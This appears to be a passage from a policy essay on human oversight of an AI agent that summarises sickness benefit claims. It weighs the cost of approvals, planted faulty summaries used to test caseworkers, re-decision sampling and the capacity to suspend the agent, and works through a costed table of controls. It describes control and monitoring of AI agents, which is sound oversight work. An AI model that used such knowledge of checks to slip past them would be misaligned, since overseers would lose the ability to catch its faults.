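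Defenders of human oversight accept much of this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, and responds by asking when oversight is effective, judged by whether it reduces risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that simply having overseers can create an illusion of control and turn individuals into scapegoats. It calls for clear roles and tests of whether oversight works, but notes that such tests are hard to design.

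The evidence supports both sides: screeners in the Allegheny study caught many faulty scores, while most judges in the bail study made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. The reply to Green therefore holds only for departments that measure what their overseers catch. One way to do this is to plant summaries with known faults among the ordinary ones, count how many caseworkers notice, and remove the planted files before they affect a real claimant. A department should not cite its caseworkers as a safeguard unless it can show that they catch such faults.

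### When limits defeat the purpose

Approval is worth its cost in time only if it takes less time than the agent saves. If an official must approve *a* actions on each claim, each approval takes *t* minutes and the agent saves *s* minutes, the department saves time only when

a × t < s.

Suppose the agent saves 30 minutes on a claim but takes 12 actions, and an official spends three minutes approving each one. The approvals take 36 minutes, so the department would do better without the agent. If the official approves only requests for documents, and three claims in ten need one such request, approvals take less than a minute per claim on average. Opening a page in the claimant's own file is easy to undo, so it needs less control than writing to a consultant or entering another agency's records.

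A limit can also prevent an agent from fulfilling its mandate. An agent restricted to medical evidence is easy to check, but it can't consider everything Joan sent. Where the law requires judgement that nobody can write down or review at a reasonable cost, the department may do better to leave that part of the work to officials.

### A benefits office with 10,000 claims a month

A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 sickness claims a month. Caseworkers used to spend an hour on each claim, but with an AI agent's summary they spend half an hour, which saves 5,000 hours a month. A full-time official works 150 hours a month, so the saving equals the work of about 33 officials. Reading a claim in full takes two hours. The office considers the following controls.

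| Control | Assumption | Hours a month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate and reference cases | 1,000 hours in the first year | 83 | Adopt |
| Yearly renewal of the authorisation | 500 hours a year | 42 | Adopt |
| Approval of changes, with replays | Two changes, 25 hours each | 50 | Adopt |
| Staff approval of requests for documents | 3,000 requests, 3 minutes each | 150 | Adopt |
| Check of the summary against a list of every document in the file | 8,500 claims, 5 minutes each | 708 | Adopt |
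| Full reading of flagged claims | 1,500 claims, 1.5 extra hours each | 2,250 | Adopt |
| Independent re-decision | 400 claims, 2 hours each | 800 | Adopt |
| Planted faulty summaries | 50 files, 1 hour each | 50 | Adopt |
| Claims decided without the agent, to keep up skills | 500 claims, 0.5 extra hours each | 250 | Adopt |
| **Total adopted** | | **4,383** | |
| Approval of every action | 120,000 actions, 3 minutes each | 6,000 | Reject |
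| Re-decision of 3,000 claims | 2 hours each | 6,000 | Reject |
| Full reading of every claim | 10,000 claims, 1.5 extra hours each | 15,000 | Reject |

The adopted controls use 88% of the time saved and leave 617 hours, or about four officials' work. These figures ignore small overlaps between the controls. Just over half the time spent on controls goes to the full reading of flagged claims, which include every file with a relative's letter. Since those files used to get only an hour each, the extra time also leads to better decisions than the office made before. If the manager needs to save more time, she could flag fewer claims, since cutting the mandate, the renewal and the approval of changes would save only 175 hours in total.

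The sample of re-decided claims consists of 300 chosen at random and 100 refusals where no consultant's form arrived. Suppose a supplier's update changes the default for missing forms from "refer to a caseworker" to "recommend refusal", nobody notices, and the office refuses 400 such claims a month. If a tenth of those refusals are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one wrong refusal in the first month. Reopening that month's refusals would take 800 hours. If the office found the fault after six months, it would have to reopen 2,400 files, which would take 4,800 hours.

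The controls also make it easier to suspend the agent. The office still employs about 63 officials, who could decide nearly 9,400 claims a month by the old one-hour method if they stopped all the extra checks. If the office had taken the full saving and kept only 33 officials, they could decide about 5,000.
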